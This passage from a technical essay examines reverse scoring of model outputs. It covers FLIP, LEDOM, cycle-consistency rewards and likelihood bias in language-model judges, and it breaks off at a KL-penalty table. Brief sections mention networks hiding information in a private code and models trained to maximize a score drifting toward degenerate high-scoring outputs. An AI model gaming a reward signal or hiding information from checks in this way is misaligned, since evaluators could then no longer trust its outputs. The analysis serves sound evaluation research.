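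Exact invertibility doesn't guarantee the right mapping. *AlignFlow* (2019) uses exactly invertible networks and shows that matching the distributions can still fail to identify the right mapping if the networks can also represent shuffled versions of it. A larger sample doesn't guarantee the right mapping either. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) considers matching two systems' responses using only the distances among them, and proves that every relabeling that preserves those distances scores the same, whatever the sample size or optimizer.

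### Assumptions that restore the inference

CycleGAN often does find sensible mappings, so something beyond its stated objective must favor them. Galanti and colleagues propose that it is a preference for simplicity. Exchanging stripes and checks takes extra computation, so a network just large enough to produce convincing shoes should learn the natural mapping. De Bézenac and colleagues instead assign a penalty to each possible change and look for the mapping with the lowest total penalty. For a wide range of penalties, there is only one such mapping. With a penalty suited to moving digits, their system scored 83.4% on the task where CycleGAN scored 0%. But such a preference has to fit the task. In translation, a preference for changing as little text as possible would favor leaving the text untranslated.

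Another option is to require the mapping to preserve distances between items as well as their distribution. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, prove that the correct match between two models' representations is then unique if and only if the data have no symmetry that preserves both. An arbitrarily small change to the distribution can remove an exact symmetry, and language has many irregularities that break symmetries. Most people write with their right hand, for example, so French text with left and right swapped would differ statistically from real French. But when the data are nearly symmetric, the difference may be too small for a model to detect. Syrota and colleagues also note that some common training objectives push representations toward highly symmetric distributions, such as an even spread over a sphere.

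A few known pairs can identify the right mapping when matching the distributions alone cannot. If the only wrong candidate is the mirror image of the right mapping, one true pair will almost always rule it out. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) prove a general version, assuming that each feature of the input affects only some features of the output. Under that assumption, matching the distributions leaves a limited set of reshuffled mappings, and a single randomly chosen pair eliminates all but the right one with probability one. On simple two-dimensional data, one pair cut the error from 0.83 to 0.17. The researchers needed ten pairs to turn outline drawings into photographs of rotated shoes, which they attribute to imperfect training and to images that only roughly meet the assumption.

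It is unclear whether sentences meet this condition, and a pair that fixes the meaning of "left" doesn't help distinguish "hot" from "cold". Pairs have helped translation a great deal, but in larger numbers. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020) found that a German–English system trained on 50,000 sentence pairs, plus synthetic pairs made from ordinary text, outperformed an unsupervised system trained on 100 million sentences in each language.

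A reverse model trained separately on human translations brings in the same kind of knowledge. Bashkirova and colleagues evaluated CycleGAN in a similar way. They trained an independent network on correctly matched images, so that it could not learn CycleGAN's private code, and had it reconstruct the input from CycleGAN's output. They also added faint noise to the intermediate image during training to discourage hidden signals. On a task that replaced one animated actor with another, the noise reduced the mean squared error of the translation from 32.5 to 22.2. A rough equivalent for text would be to paraphrase the output before passing it to the reverse model, provided that the paraphrase keeps the meaning.

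These measures make the reverse model more likely to rely on what a human would read, but a short correct answer still doesn't determine its question. To allow for this, one has to compare only the content that a good output should keep, such as the main facts of an article. Chu and colleagues suggest giving images an extra channel for the leftover detail, so that the networks can store it there instead of hiding it in the visible picture.

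An independent reverse model can still restore a dropped negation by guessing. Testing inputs in opposing pairs can catch this. If "Never mix bleach with ammonia" and "Mix bleach with ammonia" are translated into the same German sentence, no reverse model can recover both.

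## How well does reverse scoring pick the better output?

The counterexamples to reverse scoring matter less if real candidates rarely resemble them. Chatbots seldom reply in a private code, and most of their answers are longer than one word. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026), a machine translation study, notes that the result of reranking depends on whether the list contains a good candidate and how accurately the scorer finds it. A longer list is more likely to contain a good candidate, whichever scorer is used. To measure the effect of reverse scoring itself, one has to compare it with other scorers on the same candidates.

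### Relevance and correctness

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest experiment of this kind, using the round trip from response to instruction, which they call FLIP. They tested it on 1,313 instructions from RewardBench 2, in four groups, with responses from more than 40 models. Each instruction has four responses, and the scorer has to find the preferred one, so random guessing gets 25%. Thirteen general-purpose models with at most 8 billion parameters served as reverse models. The same models also acted as ordinary judges, either by rating each response from 1 to 10, by picking the best of the four, or by comparing the responses two at a time.

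Wang and colleagues repeated the test with six models of 12 to 32 billion parameters. They also quote leaderboard results for small reward models trained on preference data. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, with the best of the three judging methods in each group.

| Group | FLIP, small models | Judging, small models | FLIP, 12–32 billion | Judging, 12–32 billion | Trained reward model, 1.7 billion |
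|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 59.6 | 27.3 | 70.3 | 47.3 | 88.5 |
| Factuality | 27.9 | 20.0 | 27.9 | 32.9 | 65.7 |
| Mathematics | 27.2 | 21.2 | 26.3 | 36.1 | 72.7 |
| Precise instructions | 23.3 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 44.4 |

FLIP's headline result is an average relative gain of 79.6% over judging on small models. FLIP averaged 34.5% over the four groups, while the three judging methods averaged 17.3%, 21.0% and 19.7%, so FLIP's score was 99%, 64% and 75% higher. But all three judging methods did worse than random picks, which would have had an average relative gain of about 30% over them.

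The judges fell below chance partly because Wang and colleagues counted ties and unreadable verdicts as wrong. These made up between 21% and 36% of the judges' verdicts and 23% of FLIP's cases. On usable verdicts alone, FLIP scored 40.2% and the judging methods scored between 26.6% and 34.3%, which reduces the average relative gain to about 30%. This comparison is also inexact, because each method had a different set of usable cases. Wang and colleagues defend the stricter count by arguing that a missing verdict is useless to an automated system. The stricter count is reasonable for a developer choosing a tool, but it makes it harder to see what the score detects.

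About nine-tenths of FLIP's margin over chance comes from the on-topic group. FLIP scored 34.6 points above chance in that group, 2.9 above on factuality, 2.2 above on mathematics and 1.7 below on precise instructions. If we assume that a scorer recognizes the best response in some share of cases and guesses in the rest, FLIP recognizes it 46% of the time when the responses differ in topic, but only 4% of the time when they differ in factual accuracy.

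FLIP's results in mathematics look better when only usable verdicts are counted, with an accuracy of 39.8% and a detection rate of about 20%. The score therefore has some ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But the three judging methods were 37.0% to 37.6% accurate on their own usable verdicts, so reverse scoring added little. On factuality and precise instructions, FLIP's detection rates remained below 10%.

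Larger reverse models made a clear difference to FLIP only on staying on topic, where it gained almost 11 points. It did not improve on factuality and got slightly worse on mathematics. Judging improved with model size in every group and overtook FLIP on factuality and mathematics. A larger model is more likely to detect a wrong date, but this helps FLIP only if the wrong date points to a different question.

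Even a small model could find these errors. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs scored 65.7% on factuality and 72.7% on mathematics. The leaderboard gives partial credit for some failures that Wang and colleagues score as zero, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of around 40 points. They recommend using a trained reward model where one suits the task, and FLIP where nobody has collected preference data.

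### How errors change the reconstruction

An error lowers the round-trip score only if it changes the reconstructed instruction. In one factuality example from Wang and colleagues, the user asks for a list of 20 animated films from the 1990s. The rejected response includes several films from the 2000s, and the reverse model reconstructs the instruction as a request for films released between 1991 and 2005. The rejected response gets an F1 score of 0.186, compared with 0.381 for the preferred response. If the list had instead credited one film to the wrong director, the reconstruction would probably have stayed the same.

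Another user asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The reverse model infers a request that includes "an emoji representation of politics" from the response that follows this rule, and no request for emojis from the response with only one. The reconstructed rule is wrong, but the word "emoji" helps the better response score higher, 0.370 to 0.174. Many rules have no such visible effect on the output. A 140-word answer that stays within a 150-word limit looks like any other 140-word answer, which may be one reason FLIP did so poorly on precise instructions.

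The margin can be narrow even when the rejected response is plainly off topic. In one example, the prompt is a request for reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the rejected response describes how American public opinion changed after the bombings. The preferred response scores 0.341, only slightly above the rejected response's 0.318. Both reconstructions share words such as "reasons", "for" and "atomic" with the original prompt, and only the one from the off-topic response contains "1945".

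Despite such near misses, word overlap did better than more sophisticated comparisons. With four reverse models from one family, picks based on F1, the word-overlap measure, were correct 37.4% of the time. The figure was 36.1% for BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, and 31.8% for similarity ratings from a 32-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparisons of meaning are too loose for this purpose because they treat "New York City" and "Los Angeles" as similar, even though a request may depend on the difference between them.

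### Longer responses and shared instructions

FLIP's advantage over judging was largest for long responses, which give the reverse model more clues and fit fewer instructions. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on cases in which all four candidates were short, medium or long, and FLIP was ahead in all three sets. They excluded one-word answers and refusals, which reveal little about the instruction, so the benchmark average doesn't show how well FLIP would work for a system that has to produce either.

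That no two instructions in their data share a response is weak evidence that a response points to a single instruction, because long responses are unlikely to match word for word in any collection of this size. Even without an exact match, the score can fail if the response would also have been a good answer to another instruction. Given the correct list of 1990s films, the reverse model produced a request for "popular" films from "Disney, Pixar, or other animation studios", though the user had mentioned neither popularity nor studios. In the four worked examples that show both a preferred and a rejected response, the preferred one scored only between 0.34 and 0.42.

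### Choosing among one model's answers

Best-of-N selection usually draws on a single model, whose answers resemble one another more than the answers in the benchmark do. Wang and colleagues tested this case by having Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, generate 16 responses to each of 300 instructions from four benchmarks. On competition mathematics, choosing with FLIP raised accuracy from 23.7% for a single response to 27.1%, or about ten more problems out of 300. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the share of responses that obeyed every rule rose from 54.0% to 62.5%.

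A control experiment shows that the reverse step matters. When Wang and colleagues skipped it and scored each response by the words it shared with the instruction, accuracy fell to 22.3% on mathematics and 52.3% on IFEval, below the accuracy of a single response.

The IFEval gain is hard to reconcile with FLIP's below-chance result on precise instructions, but the candidate answers may explain it. For IFEval, Wang and colleagues used an earlier training stage of Tulu 3 because the finished model was too good for the experiment, and that earlier model may have ignored part of a request more often. They argue that gains in areas such as mathematics show that FLIP measures more than instruction-following. But off-topic or incoherent answers also tend to be wrong, so discarding them would raise accuracy even if FLIP couldn't detect a single mistake in an otherwise sensible answer. Repeating the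 test with only complete, on-topic answers would distinguish between these explanations.

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the FLIP results, so they depend on one team's prompts and choice of models.

### Reranking mathematical solutions

Mathematics problems with a single correct answer allow a more direct test. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned their right-to-left model on 100,000 mathematical examples and used it to rerank solutions from three forward models. Their score, which they call Reverse Reward, combines the forward and reverse likelihoods. They compared it with a random choice among the samples and with greedy decoding, in which the forward model writes one solution by always taking the most probable next token. These are the percentages correct on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

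| Forward model | Random sample | Greedy decoding | Reverse Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 40.7 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| OpenMath2 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| QwenMath | 73.9 | 78.0 | 80.8 |

Reverse Reward beat a random choice by 3 to 9 points, but greedy decoding achieved much of that gain with one solution and no reverse model. Reverse Reward's lead over greedy decoding is 1.0 to 2.8 points, or 5 to 14 problems. The largest gains came on much smaller tests. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, QwenMath solved seven instead of five (23.3% versus 16.7%). On another contest, which has 40 problems, DeepSeekMath solved six more, a 15-point gain, and OpenMath2 gained nothing.

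*LEDOM* is also unclear about how many candidates the score ranked for each problem. Its results table gives 64, but its experimental settings give four. The same gain would be more impressive with four, because 64 samples are much more likely to include a correct solution.

The most important missing comparison is with a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer among the samples. Like reverse scoring, it needs no labels, and it also needs no second model. If 30 of 64 solutions reach the right answer and the other 34 are spread over ten wrong ones, a majority vote will usually succeed, while Reverse Reward has to rank one of the 30 correct solutions above all 34 incorrect ones. Yin and colleagues also didn't test ranking the samples by forward likelihood alone, so the reverse model's contribution is uncertain. They acknowledge that a comparison with trained verifiers would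 be useful, but note that verifiers need labeled data.

Their proof that the score penalizes made-up reasoning doesn't fill these gaps, because it assumes that wrong answers have lower reverse likelihoods than right ones. Their direct evidence for this assumption is one selected example, the solution that overlooked the restarted download. A proper test would pair right and wrong solutions to the same problem, match them on forward likelihood, and count how often the right one had the higher reverse likelihood.

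Yin and colleagues also tried scoring solutions while the forward model was still writing them, keeping the four best partial solutions after each step. This helped OpenMath2 slightly on three of the tests, but on AIME 2024 it solved two problems, compared with three for greedy decoding and five for reranking complete solutions. They suspect the method discarded promising solutions too early.

*MITS* (2025) proposes a similar search that scores each step by PMI instead of using a reverse model. A step scores higher the more the question raises its probability, so a remark that would suit any problem scores close to zero. But a wrong calculation that uses the problem's numbers can score as high as a correct one.

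### Overall preference

In 2024, Yerram and colleagues tested reverse scoring on open-ended questions using AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied questions. Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 responses to each question, and each scorer chose one. GPT-4, a stronger model, then compared the chosen response with one of its own. They reported the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer responses.

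A single response from Gemini won 24.38% of comparisons. Choosing the response to which Gemini itself gave the highest probability raised this to 27.05%, and choosing with a reverse model trained on reversed text raised it to 32.44%. To isolate the effect of direction, Yerram and colleagues also compared similar models trained on the same ordinary text. Choosing with a model that scored the response given the question reached 24.27%, no better than a single response, while choosing with one that scored the question given the response reached 29.19%. Most of the benefit came from changing the direction, and training on reversed text added another 3 points.

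The gains were smaller with other forward models. For responses from Mixtral 8x22B, the reversed-text model had a win rate of 31.84%, compared with 30.74% for self-scoring. For responses from the smaller Mixtral 8x7B, judged against responses from the larger model, the win rates were 44.13% and 43.56%. The standard errors of the uncorrected win rates were between 1.2 and 1.5 points, so neither lead is convincing. The win rates also don't show why GPT-4 preferred the chosen responses, which may have been more accurate or may have answered the question more directly.

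Older evidence comes from machine translation, where outputs are compared with human translations, a more independent standard. In Yee and colleagues' German–English experiment, adding a reverse model and a language model raised BLEU by more than 3 points. Translation suits the method unusually well because a good translation should preserve nearly everything in its input, while an answer need not preserve the content of the question. If a candidate translation drops a clause, the reverse model will usually assign that clause a lower probability.

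### Captions

An image caption is somewhere in between, because it should describe the picture but can't include everything in it. In *Cycle Consistency as Reward* (2025), Bahng, Chan and colleagues had 11 models caption about 7,600 images. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, turned each caption back into a picture, which was scored on its visual similarity to the original. The researchers then checked how often such scores agreed with human preferences between two captions. Guessing would agree half the time.

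The raw score matched 58.6% of the preferences in one collection and 61.2% in another. GPT-4o, used as an ordinary judge, matched 61.3% and 60.0%. If the raw score identified the better caption in some pairs and was right half the time in the rest, it identified the better caption in 17% and 22% of pairs, well below FLIP's 46% detection rate for staying on topic. The tasks differ, but competing captions of the same image are usually all on topic, so a reverse score has less to detect.

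Bahng and colleagues used the raw scores to build 866,000 comparisons, covering both captions and generated images, and trained a reward model on them. It agreed with 66.5% and 63.8% of the human caption preferences, more than the raw scores did. One likely reason is that a single reconstruction is noisy. In one case, the text described a red bird next to a blue berry. The generated picture matched the text, but its layout was closer to a photograph of a blue bird than to the correct photograph, so the raw score favored the wrong one. Averaging over several reconstructions helped a little, but the gains tapered off at about five. The reward model takes the image and caption directly as input, so it can learn what generally makes a caption recoverable without depending on one generated picture.

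The choice of captions may also have helped. Bahng and colleagues deliberately included older models that write short captions with invented details. A reward model could learn to give that style lower scores, which would improve its agreement with people without making it better at checking a fluent, detailed caption against the image. *CycleCap* (2026) uses reconstruction directly as a training signal for captioning models, but it doesn't replicate the earlier ranking results.

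### Right answers to the wrong question

Reverse scoring is best at detecting whether an output responds to its particular input. The customer-service test by Bukhari and colleagues, in which correcting for blandness helped, was also about how well a message fitted a particular conversation. Placeholders replaced details such as names, so the model couldn't find the right message by matching a customer's name.

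A theorem by Yerram and colleagues helps explain this strength. It assumes a forward model that sometimes mistakes a question for another that differs by one word, and correctly answers that one instead. The reverse model similarly confuses answers that differ by one word. If the two questions' correct answers always differ by more than one word, the reverse model assigns the original question zero probability given the misplaced answer, so combining the two models removes the error completely. Yerram and colleagues present this as a simplified model of hallucination, but it covers only true answers to the wrong question.

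The answer "pandas" to the question about the animal that symbolizes the United States fits this pattern, because it would be a good answer to the same question about China. "The wild turkey" would be just as wrong, but it is an American bird, so a reverse model might well recover the original question from it.

A developer could use reverse scoring to remove irrelevant and incomplete candidates, then check the rest for errors another way. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest using ordinary judges for cases such as refusals. With small models, a majority vote among FLIP and the three judging methods scored 20.4% on their benchmark, compared with 34.5% for FLIP alone.

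## How do errors in the likelihoods distort the score?

Ranking outputs by reverse likelihood is the same as ranking them by PMI only if the probabilities are true ones. A learned reverse model gives estimates, so its score is

log q(x|y) = log p(x|y) + e(x, y)

where e(x, y) is the model's error for that pair of texts. An error that is equal for every candidate leaves the ranking alone, but unequal errors can change it. Suppose the true reverse likelihood is −10 for a good answer and −12 for a worse one. If the model underestimates the first by 3 and the second by 0.5, the scores become −13 and −12.5, and the worse answer wins.

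Many such errors come from likelihood bias, where a score varies with how predictable the wording is, even when the meaning stays the same. "Could you tell me the way to the station?" and "Station, which way?" mean the same thing, but the first is usually easier for a language model to predict.

### Where the errors come from

Some inputs are mostly stock phrases. If a user writes twenty tokens of greetings and thanks before asking about flamingos, a reverse model can predict most of those tokens whatever the output is. Only a few words, such as "flamingos", help to tell the candidates apart, but small errors on the stock words can add up. If the model's error in log-likelihood differs between two candidates by 0.1 per token, the difference over twenty tokens is 2. A chatty answer may also outscore a terse one simply because chatty answers tend to follow chatty questions.

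Language models also tend to repeat words from their context. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) studied this in LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in parallel. As an agent in a simulated household, LLaDA often retried an action that had just failed. At 208 such moments, the researchers compared the probability of the failed action with that of an alternative, first under the real task and then under ten other tasks. Changing the task reversed LLaDA's preference in only 6.6% of comparisons, compared with 44.4% for Qwen, an ordinary model that writes from left to right. Qwen had chosen the alternatives, which may exaggerate the contrast, but LLaDA clearly favored the failed action almost regardless of the task.

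In reverse scoring, the model predicts the input with the output as context, and the input may repeat words from the output. An answer that begins "You asked why the sky is blue" makes the question easier to recover, so its score should rise. But a model that overestimates how often text repeats its context will raise the score too much, and it may also raise the score of an answer that uses "sky" and "blue" to discuss something else.

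The position of a clue can also matter. Luo and colleagues examined attention weights, which control how much each token in the context contributes to a prediction. In both their forward and backward models, the weights were higher for the nearest tokens and those at the far end of the context. A reverse model may therefore make too little use of a sentence in the middle of a long answer, even if it is the only one that identifies the question.

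Finally, a reverse model may have to score outputs unlike its training data. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how accurate their right-to-left model, LEDOM, is on such outputs. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) reduce the mismatch by training a reverse model on text from the target model, the one whose prompts they want to recover. The target model generates a fixed-length continuation from each token in its vocabulary, and the reverse model learns to predict the resulting sequences from right to left. The reverse model then trains on a small set of prompts and responses. They argue that a reverse model trained on natural text would guess prompts typical of that text, not the ones that produced the target model's responses.

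Such training should make the probabilities more accurate, but it can make the score a worse check on faithfulness, as in the German bleach warning example.

### Comparing scores across inputs

Subtracting log p(x) can't change the ranking of answers to a single question, and neither can dividing their scores by the number of tokens in the question. But in a two-way score, dividing only the reverse term by that number gives the term less weight, which can change the ranking.

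Both steps also matter when a developer compares scores for different inputs, for instance to send every chatbot answer that scores below one threshold to a human for review. The table gives invented scores for one answer to each of three inputs.

| Input | Tokens | log p(x) | log q(x\|y) | log q(x\|y) per token | log q(x\|y) − log p(x) | Difference per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request for help | 6 | −8 | −7 | −1.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
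| Question about flamingos | 8 | −30 | −12 | −1.50 | 18 | 2.25 |
| Long bug report | 40 | −100 | −40 | −1.00 | 60 | 1.50 |

The total score ranks the request for help first because it is short and predictable. The per-token score ranks the bug report first and the flamingo question last. Subtracting log p(x) from the total moves the request for help to last place, because the answer made it hardly any easier to predict. Dividing that difference by length ranks the flamingo question first. But a second answer to the flamingo question with a reverse likelihood of −20 would have scores of −20, −2.5, 10 and 1.25, each lower than the first answer's.

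Subtracting log p(x) doesn't make the scores fully comparable either. A log probability is at most zero, so the difference can't exceed −log p(x). The request for help can never score more than 8, and a threshold of 10 would reject even a perfect reply to it. One could instead divide the difference by −log p(x), which gives 1/8 for the request for help and 3/5 for each of the other two. But any such correction needs an estimate of p(x), which has its own errors.

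### The same string for every candidate

The main advantage of reverse scoring is that it uses the probability of the same string, the input, for every candidate. The input may be long or full of rare names, but that is equally true for every candidate. Forward scoring uses the probability of a different string for each candidate, so a candidate can score highest because it is short or plainly worded.

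Yerram and colleagues found a case of this in document retrieval, where the query is the input and the documents are the candidate outputs. They used NF-Corpus, which has 323 test queries in simple English and about 3,600 documents with a lot of medical terminology. They measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when relevant documents are in the top ten and closer to first place. Ranking documents by the likelihood of the query given each document scored 48.08, compared with 3.89 for ranking by the likelihood of each document given the query.

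Models trained on reversed text showed the same pattern, with figures of 43.23 and 3.95, so the result depended much more on which text the model scored than on the order in which it read the tokens. Yerram and colleagues attribute the low figures to the difficulty of scoring a complex medical document from a simple query. A document's log probability also depends heavily on its length and vocabulary, so the same few documents may rank first for many different queries. By the Bayes identity, subtracting each document's log p(y) from the forward score should correct much of this.

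The direction mattered far less on MS-MARCO, where each question comes with ten passages. The ordinary models scored 54.46 for the question given the passage and 53 for the passage given the question. Precision and recall figures suggest that only about one passage in ten counts as correct. If so, a random order would score about 45, so neither direction did very well. Yerram and colleagues conclude that reverse scoring helps most when the documents are much more complex than the queries.

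A forward model can overrate one output for every input, as LLaDA did with failed actions. Reverse scoring has a further protection against this error, because the probabilities q(x|y) of all possible inputs must add up to 1 for any given output. If the reverse model overrates one input for that output, it must underrate others.

Qiu and colleagues use this property to correct LLaDA's bias toward failed actions. The model proposes 20 actions, and each action's score depends on how well the model can then fill in masked words of the task description. Suppose two tasks are equally likely. Trying the drawer again has a true probability of 0.02 under the real task and 0.04 under the other, while opening the fridge has 0.04 and 0.01. If the model inflates the drawer's probability tenfold under both tasks, forward scoring ranks the drawer above the fridge under the real task, by 0.2 to 0.04. But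 by Bayes' rule, the real task's probability given the drawer is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one-third, the same as without the inflation. Given the fridge, it is 0.8, so reverse scoring ranks the fridge higher. Rescaling the inflated probabilities to sum to 1 changes these figures slightly but not their order.

The inflation cancels only if the model's reverse probabilities follow from its forward ones by Bayes' rule, which Qiu and colleagues call an idealization. That assumption would fail if the model also copied words from the action into the task description. Reverse scoring did do better on the household tasks. LLaDA completed 14.2% of them with it, compared with 8.2% when the model scored masked words of the action instead. A newer model, iLLaDA, completed 10.1% with reverse scoring and 0.75% with the other method. On BabyAI, a test set in a grid world, LLaDA completed 17.6% with either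 method. The gains don't show that the assumption holds, because reverse scoring could also do better if its probabilities were just less distorted than the forward ones.

### Can one model's two directions disagree?

Language models can easily violate Bayes' rule, because ordinary training doesn't require their conditional probabilities to be consistent with each other. *CONTESTS* (2024), a framework for testing this kind of consistency, gives an example with two-word sentences made of "yes" and "no". Suppose a model gives the second word a 0.9 probability of being "yes", and the first word a 0.9 probability of being "yes" if the second is "yes". Multiplying these gives "yes yes" a probability of 0.81. But the same model might also give the first word a 0.1 probability of being "yes", and the second word a 0.1 probability of being "yes" if the first is "yes", which gives the same sentence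 a probability of 0.01.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) ran a related test on models' verbal forecasts. It asked for the probability that the Republicans would win the US presidency in 2024, the probability that they would win the popular vote, and the probability of each given the other. Multiplying the probability of either event by the probability of the other given that event should produce the same result. In tests of this kind, the two products differed by more than 0.04 in 58.8% of cases for GPT-4 and 68.6% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 violated a simpler rule, about an event and its negation, in only 10.9% of cases. These models are old, and a stated forecast is not a token probability, so the figures don't show how large the errors in a reverse score are.

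One known cause of disagreement is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that learns "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Suppose the training data mention an invented composer only in the form "The composer of the Lark Suite is Ada Venn". A forward-trained model can then answer "Who composed the Lark Suite?", but the correct answer may get a low reverse likelihood, because recovering the question from "Ada Venn" requires going from the composer to the work. If the question is instead "What did Ada Venn compose?", the model may fail to produce the answer but succeed in recovering the question from it.

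Yin and colleagues report that LEDOM avoids the reversal curse. For example, it put "J.K. Rowling" before "is the author of Harry Potter". A model that reads from right to left learns to go from B to A, but it would probably have trouble going from A to B instead.

Models trained from right to left also predict text slightly less well. LEDOM learned more slowly than the matching left-to-right model and ended with a higher loss. Yin and colleagues suggest that the words before a token are, on average, more informative about it than the words after it. But since a text has the same total probability in either direction, the gap must come from how easily a network learns each direction.

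In the small models that Luo and colleagues trained, the average gap grew from 0.19 standard deviations at 124 million parameters to 0.67 at 774 million. Even so, the backward models were about as good as the forward ones at telling real neuroscience abstracts from altered versions. These experiments compared separately trained models, so they don't measure how much a single model's estimates in the two directions differ.

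### What can a weak mathematician check?

Yin and colleagues based a scorer of mathematical solutions on the 7-billion-parameter version of LEDOM, although the model itself solved only 1.74% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. A forward model with the same architecture and training data solved 16.83%. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. LEDOM had her selling eight eggs instead of nine.

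The comparison probably understates what the scorer can do. LEDOM wrote its solutions from the last sentence to the first, so it wrote each conclusion before the steps that support it. The 1.74% was also measured before LEDOM was fine-tuned on mathematics. On GSM8K, choosing solutions with the two-way score gave accuracies of 84.1%, 91.0% and 96.1% for the three forward models. These are 1.4 to 3.9 points higher than for random samples and 0.5 to 2.3 points higher than for greedy decoding. Some of the gain may come from the forward half of the score.

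A model can recover a question from its solution without being able to solve the question. To mark down the solution that ignored the restarted download, a reverse model only needs to assign a lower probability to the words "from the beginning", which requires no arithmetic.

A model that can't divide can't be expected to give a lower score to a solution that says 200 divided by 2 is 90, and even one that can divide might assign the original question the highest probability. A direct test would insert one arithmetic error into each of many correct solutions, then compare the drop in reverse likelihood with the drop from leaving out a condition.

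### Likelihood bias in language-model judges

Researchers have studied likelihood bias most directly in judges, which are language models prompted to grade texts. A judge can prefer one candidate because its wording is more predictable. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured this bias by subtracting human scores from the judge's scores and correlating the difference with the text's log probability given its input. A correlation of 0 means no likelihood bias, and 1 means that the more probable a text is, the more the judge overrates it.

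For sentences written from structured data, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5's probabilities weren't available, so the researchers used Llama's for both models. The bias was stronger for relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). This makes sense because predictable wording is often fluent but not necessarily relevant to the input.

To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues gave the judge eight examples it had scored with especially strong bias, together with the human scores. Compared with eight random examples, these lowered the correlation from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama. Agreement with human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.40 to 0.46 for Llama.

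*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) also found that language models judging summaries preferred text with low perplexity. Perplexity falls as the average probability per token rises. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than humans did, and proposed that this might explain why judges prefer their own text.

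Later work suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges' preferences between pairs of answers had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity. At equal perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on a coding benchmark, judges preferred their own text even among the most predictable texts.

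Likelihood bias can also favor machine translation over human writing. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) machine-translated human texts in 30 languages into another language and back. GPT-4o tended to prefer the translated version to the original more often in languages with little training data. Judges were also more likely to choose the translated version when it was easier to predict from an English translation. Zhang and colleagues report that training a judge to represent predictability and similarity to English separately from the features it uses for grading substantially reduced the bias.

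*ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects scores taken directly from the forward probability of a summary or translation. It subtracts a tenth of a smaller model's probability for each token from the larger model's, then adds up the logs of the absolute differences. With Llama models of 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, this reduced the larger model's likelihood bias from 0.381 to 0.240 on summaries and from 0.352 to 0.137 on translations. The average correlation with human scores rose from 0.457 to 0.498 for summaries, but only from 0.566 to 0.572 for translations. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.34 to 0.20 for summaries, but for translations it went from −0.50 to −0.63, a stronger bias toward short texts.

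## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score?

A score can work well for choosing among a handful of ordinary answers and still ruin a model trained on it, because training keeps producing new outputs and shifting toward the ones that score highest. Best-of-N selection shows the start of this problem. When Wang and colleagues scored answers by the words they shared with the instruction, choosing the higher-scoring of two raised IFEval accuracy from 54.0% to 58.7%, but choosing the highest-scoring of 16 did harm. With two answers, low overlap often means that one ignored the request, but with 16, the winner is probably the one that repeats the request's wording most. Results with FLIP, their round-trip score, kept improving up to 16 candidates, but training optimizes a score much harder than choosing among 16 answers does.

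Training also produces outputs that almost never appear in reranking. The garbled reply about the canceled flight to Lisbon had a forward probability of 0.00001, so only about one in 6,000 lists of 16 samples would include it. A training run that drew a million samples for that message would produce the reply ten times on average, even if the model didn't change. But each time the reply is sampled, training makes it more probable, so it appears more often.

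### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, and the formula for the optimal model makes it possible to work out where it stops doing so. To prove the formula, write the training objective for one input x and a reward r(x, y) as

Σ π(y|x) × [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / p(y|x))]

where the sum runs over all outputs and p is the starting model. Written out in full, the formula is

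π\*(y|x) = p(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β × log(π\*(y|x) / p(y|x)) + β × log Z(x). If we substitute this for the reward, p cancels and the whole expression becomes

β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible π is π\* itself. With log q(x|y) as the reward and α standing for 1/β,

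π\*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × q(x|y)^α

A weaker penalty means a smaller β and so a larger α. The table applies the formula to the three replies about the flight, assuming the model can give no others. The last two columns show the average reverse likelihood and the divergence from the starting model, both in natural logs.

| α | Bland | Good | Garbled | Average log q(x\|y) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
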